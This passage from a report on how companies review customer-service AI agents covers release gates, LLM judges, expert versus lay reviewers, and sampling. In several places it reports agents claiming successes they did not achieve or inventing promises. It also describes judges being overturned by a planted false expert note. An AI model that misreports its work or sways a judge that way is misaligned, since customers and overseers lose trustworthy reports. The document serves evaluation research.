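None of the 125 notes blocked a release, because the gate used neither the notes nor the scores. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. The judge wrote a note about quality on 144 conversations in that set where the agent had answered, and all 144 passed.

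This is why the gate's score of zero is almost no evidence of how well the judge could detect faults. A judge that described every fault perfectly would have produced the same zero. Better categories alone would not have changed the score, because the gate would not have used them. The simplest fix for Lumivate was therefore to add the missing categories and let a bad score block a release. A more powerful judge would have made no difference until Lumivate had done both.

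The evidence that the judge actually detected the faults is weaker. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword search and did not compare them with a human reading of the same 220 conversations. Of the 125 notes, 105 were about confirmation and similar safeguards, so the judge may sometimes have repeated one complaint whether or not it applied. The notes show that the judge could describe this sort of fault, but not how often it was right.

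The study covers one agent and one brand, in small batches. The test software deliberately produced many of the long, awkward orders that the checks handle worst, so the checks would probably have caught a larger share of the faults in ordinary customers' conversations. The human readers also missed faults, so the real number is probably higher than they reported. No statistical correction can recover that number from a gate that reports zero faults. The results are good evidence that reading found far more faults than this gate did. Zhang and colleagues do not describe their analyst as a domain expert, however, so the results do not show that an expert would have found more than another careful reader.

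Other companies can set up their tests differently from Lumivate. Lyft, for example, already makes a launch depend on graded conversations. *CXBench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents in regulated industries, goes further. Its judge receives a record of what the agent did and a checklist for the task, which can include disclosures the agent must make and promises it must not make. If the agent fails one item, however minor, it fails the judge's entire part of the test. Every checklist failure the judge detects therefore counts, but the judge can still pass a bad conversation if it misses a fault or the checklist doesn't cover it.

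### Judges that can inspect the records

A company can give its judge access to more than the transcript. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such methods, argues that a judge which only reads text cannot verify a claim about something outside the text. If an agent says it has changed a delivery address, the judge has to check the order itself. For Lumivate, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the judge call the same tool as the agent to see the cart before and after each message. They expect this to catch faults between replies that new categories alone would miss, but they have not tried it.

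Tests outside customer service support this idea. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared judges on 516 recorded runs of tasks such as searching the web and using graphical interfaces. Judges that could inspect the agent's environment consistently did better than judges that could only read the record of the run.

*GAUGE* compared two judges on a set of customer-service conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. The first judge saw only the conversation and rated how it would feel to the customer. Of the conversations it rated satisfactory, 32.7% had failed. The second judge also saw the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was instructed to put policy and resolution first. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed. The second judge did better, but it had different instructions as well as more evidence, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped. A failure rate of one in five among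 approved conversations is also high for a check that decides on release.

Using a newer model as the judge did not by itself make the results reliable. The second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was least reliable on the choice that companies face most often, between two versions of similar quality. When the agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it chose the worse one in 31% of pairs, compared with fewer than 1% when the difference was larger. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 39% of the close pairs. Averaging four judges still gave an error rate of 31%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Opus also favoured Claude agents by about three quarters of a point out of seven, relative to GPT-5.5's scores.

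Advani found judges much weaker at detecting false success. Five models judged 295 runs under several sets of instructions. Advani scored each judge by how often it would rank a random false success as more suspect than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of model and instructions exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges gave too much credit to a confident ending. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the agent's last message.

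A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words of past conversations, did better. People who read the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if they read the same number chosen by the best judge. Half of the conversations the classifier picked out were fine. It also did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need labelled examples from its own service.

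These judges could not query the database, and their models were old by late 2026, so the study does not show how a current judge with access to records would perform. However, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally tell from the tool calls when an agent had claimed a success it had not achieved. One example is an agent that had to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook.

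Mohammadi's refund desk helps explain why the results differ. One judge, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on their type, even when the fault had left the reply unchanged. But it flagged the correct runs from which the faulty ones came just as often. Its flags reflected the kind of request, and it could not have detected the fault. A company that tests its judge only on bad conversations would miss this problem.

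The same model judged far better when given every step and instructions to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it largely failed to compare the reply with those steps. When the agent invented a promise, the judge flagged one wording all eight times and the other three wordings once in 42 attempts. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run.

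Mohammadi then let a language model run the desk for 60 cases, without adding any faults. The rule checks found 13 faulty runs, and the judge that checked every step flagged six of them. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the rules had passed. Mohammadi used two small models, and the larger one ran the desk and also judged the results, so a stronger judge might do considerably better. The results are still a reason to give the judge a separate instruction to compare each claim in the reply with the record, though Mohammadi did not test this.

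An automated judge may change a correct verdict even after examining the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could query databases and run code, though not in customer service. A false note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts.

None of these experiments compares a judge that has access to records with people reading a real company's conversations. Such a judge should be good at checking facts in the records, such as whether the agent issued the refund it announced. In the broadband case, it would find from the account that the agent had cancelled the line, as it said, and that the £84 fee matched the contract. A well-informed model might still flag the fee, because Ofcom's guidance is public. But if the exception existed only in the company's own practice,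 the judge could hardly apply it unless someone had added it to its instructions.

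## What domain knowledge adds to careful reading

Suppose a senior operator at a broadband company reads 100 conversations and finds 20 bad answers that had passed every automated check. An engineer who read the same conversations might have found the same 20, so the company needs to know how much the operator's knowledge of the service helped before it decides whom to pay to review conversations.

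### How to separate reading from expertise

A company could test what domain knowledge adds by giving the same conversations to the engineers who built the agent, lay readers and domain experts, with the same instructions, time and access to the traces. Someone who doesn't know who reported each fault would then decide which faults were real. If only experts made those decisions, they might side with other experts, so account records and written policy should settle as many cases as possible. A reader could catch every fault by objecting to every answer, so the company should also count false alarms.

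The value of using both groups depends on which faults each one finds, as well as how many. Suppose the conversations contain 40 real faults, and the engineers and the experts find 24 each. If they find the same 24, the company gains nothing from using both groups. If only 10 are found by both, the two groups find 38 between them, and dropping either group would lose 14.

The test would be more useful if it added a group of careful non-experts who have the company's rules and exceptions in writing. If they did as well as the experts, the company could write down what its experts know and let other people do much of the reading.

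No one seems to have published a comparison of this kind for customer service. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *GAUGE* compared different kinds of reader. The closest studies come from other fields, and each includes only part of the design.

### Doctors, other readers and automated judges

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, came closest. They used 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked factual errors. An automated judge, GPT-5, also looked for errors. General practitioners and, separately, fact-checkers then ruled on 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the readers had disagreed with each other or with the judge.

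Judged by the doctors' rulings, a single reader caught only 21% of the errors. Recall was low in all three groups and lowest among the medical professionals. The comparison was not quite fair to them, because only the students and AI researchers had instructions to consult at least one source. A doctor working from memory may pass a claim that a student looks up. The result shows that medical knowledge doesn't make someone a thorough reader, but not that it is useless for finding errors.

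MedExpert, an older collection of medical answers in which specialists had already marked errors, provides similar evidence. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the specialists had passed, and doctors confirmed an error in 51 of them, though some of these errors were arguably outside what the specialists were looking for.

GPT-5 caught 71% of the errors in the main study, far more than any single reader could expect to. It had an advantage because its own reports had helped determine which sections the doctors saw. Fresh runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model, which had played no part in that choice, still typically caught 59% to 74%, depending on the model and whose rulings counted. The judge also missed errors that people had found, so Cecil and Freedman treat it as an addition to human readers, not a replacement.

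The doctors ruled that 87% of the errors the first readers reported were real, compared with 75% for the fact-checkers. The doctors may have recognised problems that a fact-checker could not have found in any published source. They may also have given too much weight to the earlier readers' comments, which they saw before making their final decisions. The study raises both possibilities, but its data can't show which is correct.

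*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of users, experts and developers on the assistant in a Dutch diary app for people who have or have had cancer. The assistant looks for patterns in a user's record of sleep, mood and activities, and adds advice from a cancer information website. Nineteen users each rated one answer about their own diary. Six specialists from the website rated 50 answers, with two specialists rating each answer. Two developers checked every claim in ten answers.

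The users and specialists were mostly satisfied, and the specialists rated correctness 4.02 out of 5 on average. The developers, however, found that the diary did not support 21% of the 66 claims about it. The specialists could not see the diaries, for privacy reasons, and had instructions to judge only the advice. The difference is therefore probably due to what each group could see, and is weak evidence that developers are better at catching errors.

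The developers also found that 22% of the statements in the advice went beyond the website. About half of these only added ordinary examples, such as nuts or yoghurt as sources of protein. A strict comparison with the source will flag these additions, but a reviewer needs some knowledge of the subject to judge that they are harmless.

In 22 of their 79 remarks, the specialists said that the Dutch was too difficult, while the users found the answers easy to follow. Ng and colleagues suspect that their volunteers were better educated than many of the patients the specialists usually help. If so, the specialists were judging the language on behalf of patients who were not in the sample. The specialists also rated the tone lower than the users did, although they agreed little with one another about it.

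Other research compares experts only with automated judges. Szymanski and colleagues (2024) examined the limits of such judges on expert tasks, with the models of that time. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 outputs about rare diseases that physicians had scored 0.25 or less out of 1. Four automated judges then scored the same outputs with the correct diagnosis provided, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as approval. GPT-4o-mini approved 48% of these failures. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model, approved every one for which it returned a valid score.

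In one case the model's final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The physicians marked it wrong because the evidence pointed to pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. Automated judges gave it full marks. A careful reader who had the correct diagnosis could have seen that the two names differ, so the judges' mistake is better evidence of careless reading than of missing medical knowledge. The physicians' own scores also defined what counted as a failure, so the study could not detect the physicians' mistakes. All four judges were small models, far weaker than those available to companies by late 2026.

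### Careful readers without domain knowledge

Intelligent people who are looking for errors can still pass a bad answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three evaluators, all researchers in communication and technology, assess four chatbots' answers to 23 questions. Some questions were traps, including one that asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

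The evaluators also tended to treat length and many references as signs of quality. Another chatbot, planning a trip to Japan in mid-May, suggested three cherry-blossom festivals that would be over by then. The evaluators rarely objected to such misplaced information, and sometimes seemed to regard it as a bonus.

The study has no group of domain experts, so it cannot show what they would have caught. A specialist in education policy would probably have known that the charter was invented. But it takes no knowledge of UNESCO to see that a nonexistent document can't have changed. An expert who was tired or impressed by the references might also have passed the answer.

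In *A Human-Centric Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Explaining Quebec Insurance*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) had 154 students and employees of Laval University spend half an hour with a chatbot that explains car insurance contracts. The participants rated 82% of its 3,759 answers positively and fewer than 3% negatively. People who knew little about insurance trusted the answers about as much as people who knew more.

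Some of the more knowledgeable participants, however, reported serious errors. The chatbot had invented an exclusion in Quebec's standard car policy and referred one user to a different, very rare form of contract. A reader would have to know the standard policy to notice either mistake. Another participant received two contradictory answers to the same question, which anyone paying attention could have noticed. These are individual comments, so they show that knowledge helped some people find errors but not how much it helped.

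Written rules may close part of the gap between specialists and other readers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared three groups who used the same written instructions to classify the same 20 political texts, for example by whether a speech at the United Nations treated climate change as a security threat. The groups were five specialists with doctorates, the three researchers themselves (doctoral students who were not specialists in these subjects) and paid online workers.

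On the ten texts where language models largely agreed, the doctoral students chose the same label as the specialists 90% of the time, compared with 93% agreement among the specialists themselves. The online workers matched the specialists only 68% of the time. Most of the gap between the online workers and the specialists therefore seems to come from attention and general training rather than specialist knowledge. On the ten texts that most divided the language models, the specialists and the students each agreed among themselves only 60% of the time.

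Political science students know more about political texts than lay readers do, and sorting texts is easier than finding unexpected faults. Still, the result suggests that an engineer with good written rules could judge many ordinary customer-service conversations nearly as well as an expert. The engineer would be at a disadvantage when the right answer depended on something the rules left out.

### What an expert knows

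Some exceptions to written policy exist only as staff habits. A gym member writes, "I'm starting chemotherapy, can I pause my membership?" The agent answers, "Of course. You can pause it for up to three months a year." This matches the policy page, but the staff at this gym have always paused memberships for as long as a treatment lasts.

An expert also knows what will happen to the customer next. An airline passenger writes, "I can't make Friday's flight out, but I still need the one home on Sunday." The agent replies, "No problem, your Sunday flight is confirmed." This is true when the agent writes it, but many airlines cancel the rest of a booking when the passenger misses the first flight. An experienced operator would expect her to find on Sunday that she has no seat.

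Experience makes it easier to notice what is missing. When a customer tells her electricity supplier, "I'm moving out on the 3rd, please close my account," the agent may answer, "That's done, your account will close on the 3rd." An operator who has dealt with disputed final bills would want the agent to ask for a meter reading on the day of the move. Cecil and Freedman's data may show the same ability, since 25% of the medical professionals' comments were about missing information, compared with 18% of the AI researchers' and 14% of the students'. However, the medical professionals made only 149 comments, and the groups may not have read the same answers.

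Customers often describe a problem in words that mean little to an outsider. One customer writes to a British electricity supplier, "The lights are off and my key won't work," and the agent gives her the number for reporting a power cut. An operator would recognise the key as the plastic key some households use to load credit onto a prepayment meter. She may have no electricity until someone replaces the key or adds credit, and the power-cut line can do neither. An engineer who has always paid by monthly bill might see nothing wrong with the agent's answer.

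*Before the Agent Ships*, a report by the software company Gainsight, describes how one such person shaped the checks on the company's own agent, which phones business customers about renewing their subscriptions. Gainsight sells the agent, so it has an interest in making the process look thorough. The company hired Skye Maddox, who manages customer accounts at another company, to help test the agent in hundreds of simulated calls and note what went wrong. The engineers grouped her notes into types of failure and wrote an automated judge for each type.

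In one call, the simulated customer said at the start that business was bad and she might not be able to afford the renewal. The agent followed its procedure, which was to introduce itself and get consent to record before discussing anything else, and a few minutes later cheerfully asked her whether she was thinking of renewing. One of the judges now checks whether the agent acknowledges a customer's money troubles before it raises the renewal.

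Maddox also tested phrases such as "we'd need to look at this internally", which account managers hear as a sign that a customer may leave. The agent could mistake a polite evasion for agreement, and a colleague who relied on its summary would then call a customer who hadn't agreed to anything.

Gainsight says that engineers without a domain expert would probably have missed failures like these. The company reports no comparison with other readers, so this remains an opinion. Many attentive people would have noticed that the agent ignored a customer in financial trouble. Recognizing customers' evasive phrases is a better example of expertise, and a company could test this by checking whether customers who use those phrases leave more often.

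Experts and lay readers have differed most clearly on tone. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one speaker describes a personal problem and the other offers support. Three experts in communication and a larger group of online workers answered the same questions about each reply. The online workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 measures. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one worker thought the reply showed understanding or validated the other person's feelings. One such reply began, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts objected that it treated the speaker's trouble as something everybody has.

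The experts may have known more, or the online workers may have tried less hard, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Where the people receiving support had rated the replies themselves, the online workers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did on six of nine measures. This may be because both groups rated generously. Even so, a company cannot rely on its experts alone to learn how customers feel.

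Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an automated judge of warmth, agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with one another. Its median agreement with them was 0.60, compared with 0.58 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judging warmth in a short exchange depends mostly on the text itself, which may be why a general model could match the experts without knowing anything about a particular company.

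### What engineers see and experts miss

Some faults don't appear in the transcript. Suppose that in March a customer asks for an engineer's visit on 4 May, and the agent replies, "You're booked for 4 May." But the tool call gave the date as 04/05, and the booking system, which puts the month first, recorded 5 April. An expert who reads only the transcript cannot see the error, just as the satisfied shopper in *GAUGE* could not see that one T-shirt order had stayed the same. An engineer who reads the tool call may spot it at once.

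Khullar, in *Four AI Agent Failure Types That Will Not Show Up in Your QA Reports*, lists other examples: the agent contacts the wrong system, skips a required step, finishes only part of a job or replies too slowly. When an agent on the telephone takes four or five seconds to answer instead of two, callers interrupt it or ask for a person, and a transcript without timings shows only impatient customers. Khullar is a founder of Level AI, which sells software to call centres, and he gives no figures. He also goes too far in saying that none of his failures show up in a transcript, since a compliance officer can read one and recognise advice that the agent had no authority to give.

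An expert may be able to tell that an answer is wrong but not why. For example, a senior operator may know that the company repairs a certain washing machine when an agent has told a customer that it doesn't. Engineers can use the trace to find out whether the search or the model caused the error, much as Wu and colleagues traced wrong answers to the ranking.

Experts who are reading for policy and tone may also accept a total without adding it up. An agent that refunds items costing £14.99, £9.50 and £22.00 should pay back £46.49, but few readers will notice if it says £44.69. There is little direct evidence on this. In Cecil and Freedman's study, 6% of the medical professionals' comments concerned numbers, compared with 12% of the AI researchers' and 19% of the students', though, as noted earlier, the groups may not be comparable. Ordinary code can check such sums in every conversation,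 so a company doesn't need either kind of reader for them.

Experts in a subject may not know how language models typically fail. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) reports how scholars assessed a system that answers research questions. One scholar used knowledge of the field to notice that an answer relied on two conditions that can't both hold. But the scholars seem to have overlooked invented citations, which an engineer who had seen the problem before would have known to look for. The paper suggests that the scholars didn't know models often make up references, and that checking each one would have taken too long.

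Some of these blind spots come from what reviewers can see on the screen. hamel.dev's *Should product managers and engineers collaborate on error analysis?* (2025), which offers practical advice but no data, recommends that engineers and people who understand the users start by reading conversations together. It recommends that a domain expert or product manager later take charge and judge results, asking "Has an appointment been made?" instead of whether the tool call succeeded. To answer that question, the expert needs to see the confirmation, email or changed record beside the conversation. If she could see the calendar entry for 5 April, she would need no technical knowledge to notice that the agent had booked the wrong day.

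## Choosing the reviewers and the conversations they read

Experts have time to read only a few conversations, even when they can see what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. Call centres traditionally audited 1 to 3% of their interactions, according to Anshuman Singh in ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?*. Singh runs HGS UK, which manages customer contact for other companies. He gives no source for the figure and uses it to argue that AI should score every conversation. If experts read 1 to 3% of conversations at a company that has 10,000 a week, they would read 100 to 300.

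People commonly check some of an agent's work. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of deployed agents relied on human evaluation (not always by experts), 52% used automated judges, and 39% used both. These figures are a rough guide, because only 31 respondents answered this question and many came from the researchers' professional networks or from events about AI agents.

### One responsible expert or a panel

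hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one domain expert the final say on quality. It calls this person a "benevolent dictator" and suggests the customer service director for an agent that handles support. Engineers then get a single standard and don't have to wait for a committee. If a company feels it needs five experts to judge one conversation, the agent's scope may be too broad.

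A director can settle a disputed rule but may not have answered a customer for years. A senior operator probably knows the current exceptions better, so the company could have the operator read the conversations and take only the unclear rules to the director.

The recommendation is based on experience, not on a comparison of single experts with panels. It also appears in *AI Evals*, a longer guide on hamel.dev by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on testing AI products and describe their advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

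T-Tech has a panel of five assessors judge each item, and an error counts only if at least three of them choose the same category. Stoianov and colleagues report that about 95% of items reached this level of agreement. But agreement is easier when most conversations contain no error, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the assessors agreed on the faults.

A majority rule keeps one reviewer's strictness or bad day from skewing the error rate, but it can also discard real faults. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others. At least one will notice it 83% of the time, but three or more will notice it only 16% of the time. A company that uses a panel should therefore keep the notes of outvoted reviewers and have someone look into them, especially since two careful reviewers often find different faults.

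A panel also takes more of the experts' time. If an expert needs five minutes for a conversation and its trace, one person can read 100 in a little over eight hours, while a panel of five needs almost 42 hours in total. For a company that is still learning how its agent fails, one expert who reads 500 conversations will usually find more failures than five who all read the same 100. The panel makes more sense when a release depends on the measured error rate and people are likely to dispute that rate.

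One expert may not know every product. Someone who has spent ten years on broadband faults may not know which mobile contracts include roaming. Language is a harder limit, because a translation can keep the facts of a reply but lose its tone. hamel.dev recommends a reviewer who knows the customers' language and culture, and advises against relying on machine translation.

Software can help decide what that reviewer should read. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends answers to human review when they are risky, uncertain, low-scoring or clearly different between languages. Comparing languages would catch an agent that quotes a 30-day returns period in English and 14 days in French, but not one that wrongly quotes 14 days in both.

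### Operators or outside assessors

A company's own operators know its unwritten exceptions and usually already have permission to see customer records. Reviewing conversations takes them away from customers, though, and they may not be neutral. An operator who expects the agent to replace her may judge it harshly. Another may pass a bad answer because the whole team has been giving it for years.

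The guide on hamel.dev calls outsourcing this work "usually a big mistake", even though outside assessors can supply extra hours or a language that nobody in the company speaks. Outsiders lack the company's unwritten knowledge, so they tend to judge superficially, and the people who could improve the agent no longer see its failures for themselves. The guide makes exceptions for translation and for mechanical checks, such as whether a reply contains a valid email address. It also approves of hiring outsiders as the company's own experts, as AnkiHub did when it had fourth-year medical students evaluate its system for medical content.

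Reviewers' independence depends on whom they answer to, even when they come from an outside firm. If the engineering manager pays the firm and can replace it, the firm has a reason to be lenient. An in-house quality team that reports to the head of compliance may be freer to fail a release.

T-Tech's assessors are employees, but the company takes steps to protect their judgement. They train in the subject and must pass an exam on examples with agreed answers before their verdicts count. When they compare agents, they see the conversations in mixed order, without knowing which agent produced each one or how the automated judge rated it. A company could give outside candidates the same exam before signing a contract, to see how much they miss.

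Comparing reviewers by price per conversation can be misleading. An outside assessor may charge less than an operator's time costs, but the company also has to write down its rules, answer the assessor's questions and fix verdicts that overlook an exception. Outside assessors make the most sense when the rules are already clear and there are many conversations to review.

### Random samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, including those on subjects nobody expected to cause trouble. Random sampling is therefore the simplest reliable way to estimate how often the agent fails across all its traffic, but a small sample can easily miss rare failures.

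If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of containing at least one example. For a failure that affects one conversation in 100, a sample of 100 has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of including it, so reviewers would have no example to find more than a third of the time.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 30 conversations | Chance of seeing it in 100 | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
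|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 3 in 100 | 60% | 95% | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |

If experts read 100 random conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

These figures assume that the reader notices every failure she sees. If she notices only half of them, a 1-in-100 failure counts as a 1-in-200 failure in the formula. Her chance of finding an example in 100 conversations drops to 39%, and she would need to read 598 for a 95% chance. The assumption matters because single readers in the medical study by Cecil and Freedman caught only 21% of the errors.

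The number of conversations reviewed matters far more than their share of the traffic. A random sample of 100 is almost as informative about a million conversations as about 10,000. The old call-centre habit of auditing a fixed percentage therefore gives a small company too small a sample, since 3% of 1,000 conversations is only 30.

Husain and Shankar suggest starting with about that many. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), they advise a reviewer to read at least 30 conversations before accepting suggestions from software, work from a varied pool of about 100, and continue until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure. This is a sensible way to learn the common problems, but a reviewer can stop there without having seen a failure that affects one customer in 500, which may be the one that costs the company most.

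### Conversations chosen by risk

A company can find serious failures sooner by reading more of the conversations in which a mistake would do the most harm. These include conversations about refunds, complaints and bills the customer can't pay. Repeat contacts also qualify because the agent may have wrongly told the customer that it had solved the problem. Questions about a new policy qualify because the knowledge base may still contain the old one. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives the example of mental health crises, which might make up only 5% of conversations but deserve a much larger share of the reading.

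The risky group needs variety too. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a collection of insurance calls for testing compliance checks, set quotas for short and long calls, for different outcomes and for simple and complicated questions about drugs. A shop could similarly read some refund requests that the agent granted, some that it refused and some that it passed to an operator. If it read only the granted requests, it would miss the customer with the faulty kettle whom the agent had wrongly turned away.

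Risk sampling misses failures in conversations that nobody thought were risky. The gym member's request to pause her membership during chemotherapy looked routine. The broadband company would record the bereaved woman's request to close her mother's account as a cancellation, like those from thousands of people moving house. A search for "died" would find her conversation but miss one in which a customer wrote, "I'm sorting out Mum's accounts."

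Clustering, which groups conversations by similar wording, may turn up subjects that the company forgot to list. Reviewers then read a few conversations from each group. The groups depend on what the software treats as similar, so it might put the bereaved customers together or spread them among the other cancellations.

Choosing conversations by how they ended can also distort a comparison. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared five conversations by human sellers, selected in a way that favoured successful sales, with ten by an AI, selected for high engagement. The human sellers made a sale in 60% of their conversations and the AI in none. The paper attributes this gap to the choice of conversations as much as to performance. Its second phase used a larger, random sample of conversations, all by human sellers.

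### Conversations chosen by automated flags

Software can check every conversation for signs of trouble and pass the suspicious ones to a reviewer. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested flags that take little compute because they don't need a language model. The software looks for customers who rephrase a request, ask for a person or say thank you, and for tool calls that fail or repeat.

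The test used simulated airline and shop customers. Three annotators who knew AI agents well read 300 conversations and decided whether each contained enough evidence to suggest an improvement. They did not know how the researchers had chosen the conversations.

| How the researchers chose 100 conversations | Share judged informative |
|---|---|
| At random | 54% |
| At least ten customer messages | 74% |
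| Flags | 82% |

Both targeted methods clearly beat random choice. The overall difference between the flags and the length rule was small enough to be due to chance, so a company might begin with length, which is easier to measure. The annotators were not domain experts, and "informative" conversations included especially good ones, so the study doesn't show that flags find more of the failures only an expert would recognise. Those failures may produce few signals; the bereaved customer's chat, for example, was short, and every tool call succeeded.

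Other ways of flagging conversations have different weaknesses. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025), Husain and Shankar warn that a classifier favours problems it can already detect, that an unusually slow or long conversation may be good, and that customer feedback misses problems customers don't report. They advise including some randomly chosen conversations in every batch.

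Unless experts also read some unflagged conversations, the company can't tell how many failures its flags miss. Suppose an automated judge flags 500 of 10,000 conversations and experts confirm failures in 60 of them, so 12% of the flags were right. The other 9,500 conversations could contain no failures or 600, and the experts couldn't tell which from the flagged conversations, however carefully they read them.

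Flagging can miss many errors. *EviSearch* (2026) tested a system that copies results from clinical trials into a table and flags doubtful entries for people to check. The flagged entries made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of its errors, so the other 60% were in unflagged entries. Checking the flagged entries still found more errors than checking the same number at random would have. Customer service is a very different task, so the proportions there could be better or worse.

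Some companies already guard against this. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, the teams that used automated judges had the judges rate their confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, and people also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One of these teams automates insurance approvals for clinicians, where a confident mistake could delay a patient's treatment.

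### Combining the samples

A company can review a larger share of its risky conversations and still estimate the overall failure rate, provided it also reviews a random sample of the rest and weights each group by its share of all conversations. If 500 of its 10,000 conversations are risky and experts read a random 100 from each group, the risky group's failure rate gets a weight of 5% and the other group's gets 95%.

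| Group | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 500 | 100 | 12 | 12% of 500 = 60 |
| Other | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 2% of 9,500 = 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 250 |

The estimated failure rate is 250 out of 10,000, or 2.5%. Dividing the 14 failures by the 200 conversations would give 7%, which is far too high because half the sample came from a group that makes up only 5% of the traffic. About three quarters of the failures are probably in the conversations that seemed safe.

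The estimate of 190 failures is rough, because finding two failures in 100 conversations is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or roughly 20 to 670 failures among the 9,500. If an automated judge had flagged the 500 risky conversations, its estimated recall would be 24% (60 of 250 failures), but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 72%.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) ran into this difficulty. The study aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each of several tests for AI agents, to measure how many faults its scanner missed. Even with so many flagged transcripts, it struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed faults, and its estimates remained imprecise.

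How a company should divide its reading depends on what it wants to learn. In the example, experts who read 100 conversations from each group would find about 14 failures. Reading about 22 risky conversations and 178 others would give the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate from 200 readings, but the experts would find only about six failures. The first plan is probably better for a new agent, because the company needs to find failures to fix. The second suits a company that has to report a failure rate to its board.

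A company can also divide human reviews among groups of conversations according to how reliable the automated judge is in each group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews each group needs when a judge has already scored every conversation. It assigns fewer reviews to groups where the judge predicts human ratings well, and reduces the number of reviews most when the judge is much better in some groups than in others. To learn where its judge is reliable, the company first needs to have people read conversations from every group.

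Weighting works only if the company knows the size of each group and picks conversations at random within it. It can't correct the bias in a set of conversations that engineers saved because they looked interesting. *RealCompanion* (2026) tests how well AI systems use what they know about a person from past chats. Its proportional sample had 1,169 usable messages, but only 40 required the system to remember something. The researchers therefore searched for 364 more messages of that kind, but they calculated every rate that describes ordinary traffic from the proportional sample alone.

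### Protecting customers' privacy

Choosing conversations by risk leads reviewers to the most private ones, about debt, illness and death. Of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data. This is a strong reason to use in-house operators as reviewers, because they may already have permission to see the records, which engineers and outside assessors often lack.

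hamel.dev ranks the options for a team that can't freely read its customers' conversations. The team should first look for real ones that it may inspect, for example from customers who agree to share them. Next it should work with experts who already have access. After that comes removing or changing the sensitive details, and invented conversations are the last resort, because they give limited evidence of how real customers behave.

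Customers who consent to sharing their conversations may be more satisfied than those who refuse, or less worried about money, so their conversations are not a random sample of the traffic. The company can still use these conversations to find failures, but it shouldn't treat the failure rate in them as the rate for all customers.

Removing personal details can hide the failure. In the earlier example, an agent gave a man his former wife's new address. If software replaces every address with the word "address", the reviewer sees an ordinary answer about a delivery. Labels such as "caller's address" and "other person's address" would protect the woman and keep the mistake visible. Removing health information from the gym member's message would delete the mention of chemotherapy and make the agent's answer look correct. Redaction software also misses some personal details, so someone with permission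 to see them has to check its output.

Paul Dongha, head of responsible AI at the banking group NatWest, tells ITPro that companies should collect only the data they need. For a review, that might mean showing reviewers only the last four digits of a card number and deleting their copy of the conversation once the company has recorded the verdict. Automated judges raise the same privacy issue, because the company may be sending conversations to another firm's model. The insurance-approval team's contract bars its model supplier from training on medical records.

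### Repeating the review after a change

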